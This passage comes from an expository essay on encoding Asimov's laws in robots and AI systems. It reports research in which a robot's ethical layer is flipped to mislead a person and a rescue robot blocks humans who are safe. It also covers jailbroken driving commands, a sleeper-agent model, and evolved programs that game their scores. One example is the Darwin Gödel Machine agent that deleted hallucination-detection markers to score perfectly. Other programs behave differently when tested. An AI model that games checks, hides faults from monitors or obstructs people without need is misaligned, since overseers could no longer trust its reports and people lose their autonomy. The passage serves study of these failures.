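*s* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

The score is about 0.08 at the table, 0.5 at 25 centimetres away and about 0.92 at half a metre. The layer calculates one score for the person and another for the robot. A separate obedience score is 1 if the robot carries out an order, −1 if it disregards the order and 0 if there is no order.

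The layer then combines these scores according to the ranking of the laws. If the person's safety score is 0.75 or lower, the layer counts only that score. If it is above 0.75, meaning she would end up more than about 36 centimetres from the danger, the layer adds the scores for obedience and the robot's own safety. Disobeying an order lowers the total by more than the robot can raise it by protecting itself, because the obedience score ranges from −1 to 1 while the robot's safety score ranges only from 0 to 1. With ranges like these, adding the scores can produce the same choice between the Second and Third Laws as lexical priority would.

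Vanderelst and Winfield tested the ranking in four situations, using the same code each time:

| Situation | What the robot did | Ranking tested |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's own goal is dangerous, and the person stands still | Went to the safe table instead | Third Law when nothing overrides it |
| The person orders the robot to the dangerous table | Went to the dangerous table | Second Law over Third |
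| The person walks towards the dangerous table | Blocked her way, going closer to the danger than she did | First Law over Third |
| The same, but she has ordered the robot to the safe table | Blocked her way, then carried out the order | First Law over Second |

The robot behaved as the laws require in all four cases. In the second, a single spoken sentence sent the robot into danger, as strict priority among the laws would have sent Speedy.

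The experiments made prediction easy. The layer assumed that the person would walk in a straight line and stop whenever the robot came within half a metre. The dangerous table was already identified, and the layer had only two destinations to choose between when it inferred from the person's gaze where she was going. The robot could also walk more than twice as fast as she could. The results therefore show that a robot can apply the ranking once it has the right facts, but they give little evidence of how it would get those facts in a busy house.

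The layer imposes its preferred action only if that action scores at least 0.2 more than the next best, so that small measurement errors don't make the robot switch back and forth. This margin could also keep a rescuer from dithering between two people in danger. But if the two rescues scored equally from the start, neither would have the required margin, and the robot might carry on with its errand. The four experiments did not test this because each had only one endangered person.

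In *An architecture for ethical robots*, an earlier version of the work, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) explained that engineers could add a separate ethical layer to many kinds of robot, inspect it independently of the controller and use its records to justify the robot's choices. In principle, the layer could also supervise an evolved controller, because it checks proposed actions however the controller produced them. It would still need an accurate model of that controller to predict what the robot would do next.

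### Turning the helper against the person

Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) then showed in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* how easily someone could misuse the layer. They imagine a woman playing a shell game. She wins money if she picks the cup that hides a ball, and her robot assistant, Walter, has X-ray vision and can point to the right cup.

In the laboratory version, two buttons on the floor replaced the cups, and a NAO robot again played the person. Only the assistant knew which button was correct. About once a second, it considered five actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing at either button. It assumed that the person would go wherever it pointed.

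For each action, the assistant calculated a score *h* for the person and a score *e* for itself, with the same curve as before. A high score meant ending up far from the wrong button. One line of code then determined the value *q* that the assistant tried to maximise, and the researchers wrote three versions of that line:

- Helpful: *q* = *h*
- Competitive: *q* = *e*
- Aggressive: *q* = −*h*

Suppose the person is walking to the correct button, a metre from the wrong one. If the assistant does nothing, *h* is almost 1. If it points at the wrong button, she goes there and *h* falls to about 0.08. The helpful assistant chooses the action with the higher *h*, so it leaves her alone. The aggressive one chooses the action with the higher −*h*, and since −0.08 is higher than −1, it points her to the wrong button.

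The robots behaved as these formulas predict, in three runs of each case:

| Version | Person heads for the correct button | Person heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Does nothing | Points to the correct button, and she switches |
| Competitive | Goes to the correct button and blocks her | Goes to the correct button and lets her lose |
| Aggressive | Points to the wrong button, and she switches | Does nothing |

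Vanderelst and Winfield call this result "hardly surprising", and they are right. A robot that can predict what will help someone can also predict what will hurt them, so protection depends entirely on how the robot values its predictions. In this design, one line of code determined that.

The researchers changed the line on purpose, so the experiment does not show that an ethical robot will turn aggressive by itself. Some safeguards would also be less fragile. A bumper that cut the tea robot's power on contact, for example, would still work after someone reversed the sign in its software. But the experiment does suggest that designers of evolved robots would want to put the line that assigns values to outcomes where evolutionary search cannot alter it. Otherwise, a single mutation might turn *h* into −*h*, and selection would keep the change if it raised the robot's fitness.

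Vanderelst and Winfield worry more about people misusing robots. A dishonest manufacturer could hide a self-serving rule in its robots, a user or technician could choose bad settings, and a hacker could change the rules of a whole fleet of driverless cars. They argue that explicit ethics makes hacking easier because changing a few rules can change how a robot behaves. This is plausible, but they did not have anyone attack robots with and without an Ethical Layer to test it.

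Vanderelst and Winfield's views also changed between 2016 and 2018. In their 2016 account of the layer, they saw an advantage in letting different users have different ethical settings, but in their 2018 paper they recommend that robots have no user-adjustable ethics. In an earlier version of that paper, *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016), they still advocated ethical robots, provided that legislation prevented misuse. By 2018 they had serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars, even with strong governance.

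### A rescuer that blocks people who are safe

The NAO experiments assumed that a person's destination was easy to infer. A student project at the University of Bergen made the destination harder to infer. In *Implementing Asimov's First Law of Robotics*, Alvarez, Berge and colleagues (2017) simulated a robot and a human on a 15-by-15 grid with lava on some squares. Both moved one square at a time at the same speed. The robot knew which way the human was facing and how close the lava was, but not where the human was going.

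To program the First Law, the students had to define its terms. "Injuring" a human meant moving into the human's square. "Allowing harm" meant letting the human step into lava, and "inaction" meant not trying to prevent it. In the main scenario, the robot rated the danger to the human as low at six squares from the lava and high at four or fewer. When the human came too close, the robot left its route and stood in the way.

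This worked when the human was heading for the lava. The students then moved the human's goal so that the route passed near the lava without crossing it. The robot still tried to block the human, even though the human was safe. It had not broken the First Law as the students had defined it, because blocking someone's path is not an injury.

With a short danger distance, the robot reacts only when the human is very close to the lava, so it interferes less but may arrive too late, since it cannot move faster than the human. A longer distance lets it save more people, but it also obstructs more who were never in danger. The First Law gives no guidance on where to set the distance, because it ranks any harm above any amount of interference.

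The students left out the Second Law, but they point out that including it would not have let a human stop the rescue, because the robot would believe that obeying conflicted with the First Law. A more intelligent robot could keep its owner safe by persuading her never to leave the house. The students considered widening "harm" to include loss of autonomy, but people disagree about what violates their autonomy. Each user would therefore have to specify part of the law, and the law would no longer be simple or universal.

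In another scenario, two humans were in danger and the robot failed to save one of them. It was programmed to help the human nearest to the lava first. If both were equally close, it chose the one who came last in its list. This avoids weighing equal claims against each other, but it makes a person's rescue depend on the order of the list.

The failed rescue also raises the question of whether a robot that tries to save someone and fails has obeyed the First Law. By the students' definition it has, because they define inaction as making no attempt. But a robot could then satisfy the law with a feeble effort, and nobody has specified how much effort is enough. If the law requires success, no robot can be sure of obeying it, because people can change direction at any moment. Alvarez and colleagues conclude that a plan that is not certain to succeed may satisfy a utilitarian, who judges actions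 by how much good they do overall, but cannot satisfy the First Law.

The simulation was small and included no physical robot or real people. It still shows that a program can follow its version of the law correctly and behave in a way that hardly anyone would want.

### The laws as written instructions

The designers of all these machines had to translate the laws into distances and scores. Language models can take the laws in plain English, so their developers can skip that step. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) studied this approach at Google DeepMind in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. They use "constitution" to mean a list of rules that a developer places at the start of a model's instructions.

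The researchers built a test called the ASIMOV Benchmark. Some of its questions come from photographs of homes and offices to which an image generator added a hazard, such as a chainsaw or a small child. Others come from American hospitals' injury reports or from ethical dilemmas. In a typical question, a robot chef is told to leave the kitchen while the stove is on, and the model must judge whether this violates its constitution. The score is the percentage of judgements that match those of human volunteers or raters.

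The researchers also ran the test in an "adversary" mode, telling the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but still follow its constitution strictly. This imitates a model that someone has corrupted, and measures how much protection the written rules provide when the model's own judgement is unreliable.

*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025), a companion test, takes its questions from fiction. A language model recalled scenes from 824 books, films and other works in which a machine makes an important decision, and then wrote alternative decisions. Three people labelled the answers in a small evaluation set, and the main results cover the 189 answers on which all three agreed.

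The table gives the percentage of judgements that matched people's, all from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro model:

| Rules given to the model | ASIMOV, normal | ASIMOV, adversary | SciFi, normal | SciFi, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6 | 33.6 | 79.4 | 23.3 |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1 | 65.1 | 91.0 | 70.9 |
| Hippocratic Oath | 85.6 | 58.1 | 93.7 | 64.6 |
| Nine principles from Anthropic | 86.4 | 69.8 | 91.0 | 76.7 |
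| Generated rules with the best average | 87.7 | 80.9 | 91.5 | 92.3 |

Asimov's laws perform respectably, but the comparison with no rules overstates their benefit. A model without a constitution has no rules to check for violations, so the researchers asked it whether an action was desirable. That question is vaguer, and an instruction to swap good and bad directly reverses the answer. The comparisons between sets of rules are fairer, and in those the laws do about as well as other short lists.

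Even in normal mode, the rules may contribute little to a good score. With the rule "Do no harm", the score on the ASIMOV Benchmark was 86.3%, slightly higher than with Asimov's laws. That rule gives almost no guidance, so the model must have relied mainly on what it had already learned about harm. On the questions drawn from hospital reports, Asimov's laws raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo from 90.6% to 92.0% but lowered Gemini's from 89.7% to 87.6%. That part of the test had only 163 human labels, so neither difference means much.

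The best rules in adversary mode were long and specific. Sermanet and colleagues had a model write a rule for each dangerous situation it generated, merge rules that overlapped and then look for cases in which a rule would go wrong. The researchers suggest that specific rules work better because they leave less to interpret. For example, a corrupted model has less room to reinterpret a rule against leaving a fenced area than a rule against causing harm. But the best set for the ASIMOV Benchmark has 128 rules and runs to about 300,000 characters, which makes it slow for a robot to use and hard for a person to check. One shorter generated rule forbids touching door handles without adult supervision, which might suit a hospital but would be impractical for a robot that carries tea between rooms.

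### What happens when a model amends the laws

The researchers also let a model improve Asimov's laws by finding exceptions. For example, the ban on injury would stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so the model added that the robot should minimise harm. This seems sensible and is close to Winfield's rule of choosing the least unsafe outcome.

On SciFi-Benchmark, one round of amendments raised the laws' score in normal mode from 91.0% to 95.8%, or nine more correct answers out of 189. In adversary mode, the score fell from 70.9% to 45.0%, or 49 fewer correct answers. On the ASIMOV Benchmark, ten rounds of amendments made the laws worse in both modes. A likely reason is that "do not injure" is easier to apply literally than "minimise harm", which requires a judgement about what is harmful. In adversary mode, the model is told to get that judgement wrong. So an exception that makes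 a rule more sensible can also make it easier to evade. However, amendments helped many of the generated constitutions.

Adding the Zeroth Law made almost no difference on SciFi-Benchmark. The score stayed at 91.0% in normal mode and rose by three answers in adversary mode. The result doesn't settle whether the Zeroth Law is dangerous, because a model choosing from a short list of answers has little opportunity to act on its own guesses about humanity.

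### Judging an action and taking one

Both benchmarks test judgements about words or pictures, not physical actions. A model may recognise that a robot should not swing a knife near a child, but the robot may still cut the child because its camera misses her or its arm moves too far.

In one live demonstration, a model watched a video call and checked instructions against a constitution. It correctly objected when someone proposed using a knife on a hand. It also objected to cutting a banana, because the constitution protected fragile items, and to cutting an egg, because it classified the egg as a living thing. The researchers consider the banana objection a failure of common sense and the egg a moral question on which people disagree.

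In a test closer to robot control, Sermanet and colleagues took seven driving situations in which other researchers had tricked a model into giving a dangerous command, such as driving into a pedestrian, and asked a second model to check each command. With Asimov's laws, including the Zeroth, the checker scored five out of seven (71.4%). After five rounds of amendments it scored 100%, but so did a checker with no constitution, only careful instructions to reason about safety and ignore tricks. The researchers propose a separate "safety brain" to check commands in a real robot, much as the Ethical Layer does, but they did not build one for this study.

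Another weakness of SciFi-Benchmark is that the same model recalled the stories, wrote the questions and answered them. It may have done well because it already knew how people judge HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, for refusing to let an astronaut back in. The fictional machines' own decisions matched human judgements only 21.2% of the time, but writers need machines to make bad decisions. The paper suggests that a broadly intelligent AI is unlikely to misunderstand its instructions so badly that it turns the world into paperclips. The results support only the narrower claim that Gemini can recognise this as a bad idea when asked. The paper also lists deception and hidden goals among the ways a model might behave badly despite a good score.

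### Using the laws to train a model

A constitution guides a model while it is in use. In the June 2026 preprint *Emergent Alignment*, Kolář instead used Asimov's laws during training, to change the model itself.

Kolář started from an earlier finding that training a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. He trained a small model to cheat at programming tasks and added a step that he calls a "conscience". A frozen copy of the model reads each answer together with the three laws and labels it ethical, neutral or non-ethical. When it finds a non-ethical answer, it writes a better one, and training pushes the model towards the better answer and away from the bad one. The training minimises a total error, or loss:

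Total loss = task loss + 0.1 × ethics loss

The task loss measures how badly the model does the programming task, and the ethics loss measures how much it still favours the bad answers. In this form, the laws act more like a finite penalty than a constraint, and nothing blocks an answer that violates them after training.

A larger model then scored the trained model's answers to 24 harmless questions. The average was 91 out of 100 with the conscience step, compared with 85 without it, and the trained model did just as well on the programming task. The step added about 3% to the training time. The improvement looks real but modest. A different technique, which adjusts a model's internal activity directly, scored 90. The scoring was also imperfect, because the larger model sometimes gave only 85 or 90 to answers that Kolář considered perfectly acceptable.

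Asimov's wording contributed very little. Kolář got nearly the same results with the Zeroth Law added, with the question of what Jesus would do, and with the legal standard of a reasonable person. This fits the strong score for "Do no harm" on the ASIMOV Benchmark. In both cases, the rule seems mainly to prompt the model to apply moral standards it already has. If so, the rule is only as reliable as those standards, and a model with bad ones could be given the same three laws and still rate its own conduct as acceptable.

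Kolář writes that a model trained in this way "will not willingly do evil", but one of his experiments gives a reason for caution. He applied the method to a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave normally until a particular trigger appears. The conscience step found nothing wrong before the trigger appeared, because every answer it examined was acceptable. It detected and corrected the bad behaviour only afterwards. These experiments involved text and code, but a robot could have the same problem, since a check on past behaviour cannot correct a fault that has not yet appeared.

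## Why can evolutionary search produce behaviour that its designers would forbid?

Evolutionary search can produce forbidden behaviour because it selects controllers by their scores. A score may leave out a rule, give it too little weight or miss violations. If a robot keeps evolving, random changes can also disable a safeguard.

Most of the evidence comes from simulations, computer programs and language models, and very little comes from robots that work among people. Other optimisation methods can also produce behaviour that their designers would forbid, and recent experiments do not settle whether evolution is better or worse than reinforcement learning in this respect.

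### Rules that are missing from the score

A fitness function affects evolution only through what it measures. Suppose the tea robot earns points for deliveries and loses none for shoving people. A controller that shoves people will then have as many descendants as an equally fast one that waits for them to move. If shoving clears the hallway sooner, the controller that shoves will have more descendants.

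The usual result is specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated measure while defeating its purpose. In one case that Lehman and colleagues collected, Peter Krcah wanted to evolve simulated creatures that could jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Evolution produced some real jumpers, but also tall, motionless towers whose centre of gravity was high from the start.

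Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height above the ground reached by the block that had started lowest. Some of the new creatures scored nearly ten times as well but still did not jump. Each was a long pole with a few large blocks on top. It kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

Krcah had not thought of towers or somersaults, so he had not forbidden them. Lehman and colleagues point out that fitness functions often omit what experts take for granted. People take many moral rules for granted too, so a designer may remember to penalise collisions but forget to penalise the robot for locking residents in their rooms to keep the hallway clear.

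### Penalties that a large gain outweighs

Now suppose the designers do include the rule. They are evolving a controller for a tea robot in a care home, and the search produces two good candidates. Controller A makes 10 deliveries an hour and never hits anyone. Controller B makes 14, but in each hour it has a 1% chance of colliding with a resident. If each delivery earns one point and each collision costs *P* points, their average scores per hour are:

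A: 10

B: 14 − (0.01 × *P*)

B wins on average whenever the penalty is below 400 points, the value of 400 deliveries. Even a penalty of 300, as many points as A earns in 30 hours, lowers B's average only to 11, so B still wins.

The break-even penalty is the gain in deliveries divided by the chance of a collision, which here is 4 / 0.01 = 400. If B had a 0.1% chance of a collision, the break-even penalty would be 4,000. The designers have to choose the penalty before they know how fast or how dangerous the evolved controllers will be.

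If the penalty is enormous, the search may settle on robots that stay in the kitchen. Early in the search, nearly every controller drives badly and hits things, which gives it a large negative score. A controller that never moves does better because it scores zero.

### Harms that are too rare for the test

The designers could drop the penalty and reject any controller that collides during testing. This turns the rule into a constraint, but only for collisions during the test. In a ten-hour test, B has a 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, chance of avoiding a collision, so it usually passes.

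A large penalty has the same weakness in such a short test. With a penalty of 1,000 points per collision, B's long-run average falls to 4 points an hour, well below A's. But B still outscores A by 140 to 100 in the 90% of tests without a collision.

Repeating the test every generation does not necessarily remove B either. Suppose controllers that pass leave copies in proportion to their deliveries. For every 10 copies that A leaves, B leaves 14 if it passes and none if it fails, which averages about 12.7. The ratio of B to A therefore grows by about 27% per generation. If B starts as one controller in a hundred, it will on average make up more than half the population after 20 generations, even though the computer rejects every controller that collides during the test.

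With these numbers, selection would favour A over B only if B's chance of a collision were above about 3.3% an hour. The designers meant to forbid collisions, but their test sets a risk threshold that they never chose.

Longer tests help, but the designers would need about 300 hours of driving to have a 95% chance of seeing B collide. Testing 80 controllers for that long in each of 100 generations would take about 2.4 million hours, or more than 270 years. Designers therefore have a strong reason to test in simulation, which can run much faster than real time.

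But a simulator can score dangerous behaviour as safe. In 1997, Robert Feldt used evolution to design software that would brake aircraft landing on a carrier. His fitness function rewarded low mechanical stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Almost immediately, the search produced software with nearly perfect scores. The software applied a force so large that its value overflowed the computer's memory and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded a gentle landing. On a real carrier, the same software could have killed the pilot. Feldt had included safety in the score, but his measurement of it failed when the forces were most dangerous.

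A candidate may also behave differently during a test. Charles Ofria studied digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to prevent them from evolving to do so faster. He measured each mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. The rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received them.

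Ofria then made the test inputs vary as they did in the normal environment. Certain tasks sped up an organism's copying, and some organisms evolved to perform them only part of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then copy itself faster than its ancestors. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates in the normal environment and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

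The organisms that happened to respond differently in the test survived it and passed the response on to their descendants, without any plan to deceive him. An evolved robot could pass a safety test in the same way if its sensors could detect some difference between the test room and the care home.

### Safeguards that mutation removes

A robot that keeps evolving after its release can also break a rule because a mutation disables the code that enforces it. Suppose its controller contains code that stops the wheels when someone is close, and a mutation has a 1% chance of disabling this code in each generation. If the change doesn't affect fitness, a lineage has only about a 37% chance of still having the working code after 100 generations. If stopping for people lowers fitness by reducing deliveries, selection will favour robots in which the code no longer works.

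This is how the predator robots described earlier lost their ability to avoid walls. Lehman and colleagues report a related result from an experiment on digital organisms that secreted a molecule useful to their neighbours. When the researchers increased the fitness penalty for making the molecule, most populations quickly lost the genes for it. Some populations consistently kept them because their secretion genes overlapped with genes essential for metabolism. A mutation that stopped the secretion would usually have damaged those essential genes too.

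This suggests one way to make a safeguard last. If the tea robot used the same code to detect people and to find its way around the house, a mutation that stopped it detecting people would also ruin its deliveries.

A safeguard that evolution cannot delete may still become ineffective. In another of Krcah's experiments, mutations could shrink and move a creature's body parts but never remove them. One swimming creature had a large block left over from early in its evolution that had begun to interfere with its movements. Over later generations, the block shrank to the smallest permitted size and moved to where it interfered least. A safety routine could likewise remain in a robot's code while its braking force shrank to almost nothing.

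### What the collection shows about frequency

Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions and describe the result as a "greatest hits" collection. The collection shows that these failures happen in many kinds of experiment and to experienced researchers, but it gives no failure rate, because nobody counted the experiments in which evolution did what the researchers wanted.

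The scientific literature probably underreports such loopholes, because researchers who find one tend to fix the fitness function and publish only the final, successful experiment. Lehman and colleagues suggest that evolution most often surprises researchers when what they actually select for differs from what they intended to select for. This is an informed judgement, and they propose a survey to measure how often surprises occur.

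Some of the surprises were improvements that a designer would have lost by rejecting everything unexpected. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small robots to drive towards a light and expected them to use a well-known steering method. Many of the robots spun towards it instead. Spinning looked inefficient, but it coped better with differences between individual robots and was less likely to leave them stuck in corners.

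### Forecasts about robots that reproduce

In the cases so far, people could stop the experiment and fix the code. In a 2021 paper, Eiben and colleagues describe three risks that could arise if physical robots reproduced and evolved outside a computer. These are forecasts about machines that did not yet exist in the form they imagined.

The multiplication risk is that robots might reproduce so quickly that they use up space, energy or raw materials. Eiben and colleagues compare this to a plague of locusts, which destroys crops even though each insect is harmless on its own. The robots would not need human-level intelligence to do serious damage.

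The maladaptation risk is that evolving robots for a task might favour behaviour that helps with the task but harms people. For example, robots that need building materials might take stones from houses or rubber from car tyres. At worst, they might injure people who get in their way.

The domination risk is that robots might become more capable or emotionally steadier than people and begin to arrange people's lives for them. Eiben and colleagues compare this to a parent limiting where a child may go. Such domination could arise without physical injury and without anyone selecting for it, much as Asimov's later robots come to manage humanity for its own good.

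The maladaptation risk has the best support because it involves the same mechanism that produced Krcah's towers and Feldt's brakes. The multiplication risk requires robots that can build other robots from materials they find, which is a much harder engineering problem than evolving a controller. The domination risk is the most speculative because it assumes abilities far beyond those of any evolved robot in the experiments described here.

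Eiben and colleagues acknowledge that such concerns may seem far-fetched. They expected the first robots that reproduce and evolve at least partly by themselves to arrive within a decade, or by about 2031. They raise the risks early because safeguards might come too late if designers waited for the machines to appear.

### Does the problem belong to evolution?

A defender of evolutionary methods could reply that any optimisation method that searches hard for high scores, evolutionary or not, will find ways to get them that nobody wanted. Lehman and colleagues compare their cases to "reward hacking", the usual name for specification gaming in reinforcement learning. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using an evolutionary system for mathematics, also describes reward hacking as common in both kinds of method.

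This reply is largely right, because the delivery example would work just as well if reinforcement learning had produced controllers A and B. Designers therefore cannot avoid the problem by switching to another optimiser, but this does not make evolved robots any safer.

Designers can build constraints into selection by discarding every candidate that breaks a rule before comparing scores. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model rewrites programs and an evaluator scores them, does something similar for correctness. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only top-ranked programs that are also correct go back into the population. In the experiments of *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), a fixed part of the program defined which outputs were invalid, and evolution could alter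 only a separate block of code.

Such a check cannot enforce a rule that the designers left out of it. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for programs that would shrink a language model's working memory by choosing which entries to keep within a fixed budget. In two of the four runs in one experiment, the evolved programs had lost a few characters of code and kept every entry, so they scored exactly as well as a model with no compression. The budget was the most important rule of the task, but the evaluator never checked that the number of entries matched it.

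The check may also cover too few cases. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve exploited evaluators that checked a condition only at separate points when it was meant to hold everywhere. For example, a formula that is supposed to be positive everywhere can pass such a check by being positive at those points and negative in between. Similarly, a robot could have no collisions during a ten-hour test but collide later. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) also warns that an apparently perfect score may come from a weak set of tests.

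A program can even change what the words in a rule mean. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, one AlphaEvolve user reported that the system had created a new type of list and redefined its "length". The researchers had a second AI system check each experiment for common loopholes before it began. This review caught many, but reward hacks still often emerged during the search.

Evolutionary search can restore a dangerous ability that designers have disabled in the hardware. In one case from Lehman and colleagues, researchers were evolving ways for a robot arm to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. They disabled the motor that opened and closed the gripper, and expected the arm to push the box around clumsily. The search instead found movements that struck the box at just the right angle to force the fingers apart without the motor, after which the gripper held the box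 firmly.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The evolving programs in the examples so far could not read the rules, but *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that could. It evolves coding agents, each made of an unchanging language model and ordinary code that directs the model's work. An agent examines its results, proposes an improvement and rewrites its own code to produce a new agent. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to an archive if it runs and can still edit code. Agents with higher scores are more likely to become parents.

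The method worked well on its main task. Over 80 rounds, the agents went from solving 20% of the problems on one programming benchmark to solving 50%.

Zhang and colleagues then used the system to correct a fault. During long tasks, the language model sometimes falsely wrote that it had run a software tool and made up the tool's output. For example, it might report that a program had passed all its tests without having run any. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code insert markers whenever it used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own writing, the model was imitating a tool instead of using one. An agent earned up to one point for avoiding invented tool use and, once it had done so, up to one more for using tools in every call to the model. The final score was the average over three tasks.

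The system ran for 150 rounds. Agent 96 scored 1.67 by making real progress on the problem. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its line of descent. The invented tool use continued, but the checker could not detect it because the agent's code no longer inserted the markers.

The instructions had told the agents not to change the markers, but the score used for selection did not include that rule, so agents that broke it lost no points and earned the top mark. Programs could ignore the memory budget for the same reason. Lehman and colleagues describe an earlier case in which an evolved program deleted the files that contained the correct answers, after which the test gave every program a perfect score.

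Zhang and colleagues report, without giving a rate, that the agents gamed their scores less often when the scoring functions were hidden. Hiding the functions did not eliminate gaming. Agent 114 could not see them, but it could still edit the markers they depended on.

This evolution was unusual because a language model made the changes deliberately, whereas mutations in the maze robots were random, so part of the fault may lie in how that model followed instructions. However, selection would have favoured a random change just as strongly if it had removed the markers. A designer who looked only at scores would have chosen agent 114, but the researchers discovered the problem by inspecting the agents and used the archive to trace the modification responsible.

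### Does evolution game rewards less than reinforcement learning?

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, however, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained language models with evolution strategies, a form of evolutionary search that adjusts long lists of numbers, and found less reward hacking than with reinforcement learning.

Their method starts with one model and makes 30 copies, adding different random noise to the numbers, or weights, that determine how each copy behaves. It scores the copies and moves the original model towards the noise that did well and away from the noise that did badly:

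*θ*(new) = *θ*(old) + *α* × average of (*Zₙ* × *εₙ*)

*θ* is the model's weights, *εₙ* is the noise added to copy *n*, *Zₙ* is how far that copy scored above or below the average, and *α* is the step size. The process then repeats. The researchers compared this method with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that has a model write several answers to the same question and strengthens those that score better than the rest.

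The evidence on reward hacking comes from a task in which models had to learn to answer briefly. The reward was highest when an answer had the same length as the shortest correct one:

Reward = −|length of answer − length of shortest correct answer|

The shortest correct answer to "Name a primary colour" is "Red". It earns the maximum reward of zero, but so do "Cat" and any three punctuation marks, because the reward does not depend on whether the answer is correct.

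Models trained with GRPO sometimes exploited this gap by writing short strings of meaningless symbols. This happened when there was little or no penalty for drifting from the original model's behaviour, and a larger penalty prevented it. Models trained with evolution strategies had no such penalty and never showed the problem.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that evolution strategies reward a group of similar models rather than a single one. If a trick works only with one set of weights, most of the noisy copies will fail at it, and the search will move away from it. GRPO adds randomness to each word as the model writes, which gives the model more chances to find, by accident, a single symbol that earns a high reward. The researchers present this as a hypothesis that still needs direct evidence.

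The result is narrow because it rests on one task and one model, with four runs for each setting. GRPO also avoided the problem when its drift penalty was large enough, so the experiment does not show that reinforcement learning must game the reward.

There is also some doubt about the comparison itself. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated part of the work, using a number puzzle on which Qiu and colleagues had found evolution strategies far superior. For the same small model, the two teams reported very different accuracy:

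| Team | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 13.9% to 14.8% |
| Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |

Abdi and colleagues suggest that differences in software, settings or evaluation may explain the gap. They did not repeat the test of reward hacking, but if details like these can reverse the ranking on a puzzle, they might also affect how often GRPO learns to write nonsense.

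An older case shows that evolution strategies can exploit a loophole. Lehman and colleagues describe a team at the University of Freiburg that used a simple version of the method to play the Atari game Q*bert. The evolved player found moves that finished the first level without starting the next. Points kept accumulating, and the best known score rose from about 24,000 to nearly a million. If the explanation from Qiu and colleagues is right, evolution strategies resist only fragile tricks. A trick that still works after small changes to the controller, as a tall tower would, can score well across all the nearby controllers.

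Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, compared evolution and reinforcement learning on loopholes in human rules. They took 32 real regulations in which people had once found loopholes, removed the later corrections and rewarded a language model for strategies that achieved good results in a simulation of each system. They did not ask the model to look for loopholes. They then counted how many of the historical loopholes each method rediscovered with the same number of attempts:

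| Method | Historical loopholes found | Share of its strategies that matched one |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 90.85% |
| Evolutionary search over prompts | 53.44% | 78.73% |
| Many attempts with no learning | 53.75% | 84.34% |

Reinforcement learning exploited the rules more than evolutionary search did, a difference in the direction claimed in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*. But evolutionary search found more than half the loopholes, about as many as the unchanged model found through repeated attempts. The evolution here also differed from that paper's method, because it changed the instructions given to the model rather than the model's weights. Liu and colleagues found that larger penalties only slowed the search for loopholes during reinforcement learning, as the delivery example suggests.

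Evolution strategies may have a different weakness. Abdi and colleagues trained a small model on the number puzzle and regularly retested its existing ability at everyday reasoning. With evolution strategies, the model stopped improving on the puzzle after about 200 rounds, but its everyday reasoning kept getting worse and ended about 10% below its best level. With GRPO, everyday reasoning stayed stable. This is probably because evolution strategies changed nearly all of the model's weights, and the total change after 500 rounds was about a thousand times larger than with GRPO.

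The lost ability did not contribute to the puzzle score, so selection did not preserve it. A safety rule that does not affect the score could be lost in the same way, although Abdi and colleagues tested reasoning, not safe behaviour, and measured forgetting in only one model. A later paper, *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026), examines whether the method necessarily causes this kind of forgetting. Designers who use the method have good reason to keep retesting old safeguards, even after the score on the new task has stopped changing.

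## Can a robot that weighs probabilities keep a rule against harm?

A robot that weighs probabilities can keep a rule against harm, but only if the rule specifies how much risk it allows. Nearly every action has some chance of hurting someone, so a ban on all risk would forbid almost everything the robot could do. A ban only on actions certain to cause harm would almost never apply, because harm is rarely certain in advance. Philosophers and engineers have proposed several rules between these extremes, but each permits something its designers would probably want to forbid.

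Asimov's First Law gives no guidance on uncertain harm. The problem is common in ethics, where well-known examples, such as a runaway trolley that will kill either one person or five, often assume that every outcome is certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out that the principles drawn from such cases are often hard to extend to risk.

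### A robot police officer and a hitman

One response is to replace the laws with a number for each possible outcome. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) illustrates this with a robot police officer that sees a hitman aim a gun at a victim. The First Law forbids the robot both to shoot, which would injure a human being, and to hold fire, which may allow one to come to harm.

In Hibbard's example, each person may end up dead, wounded or unhurt, which gives nine outcomes. Each outcome has a value from 0 to 1, and the robot estimates how likely it is under each action:

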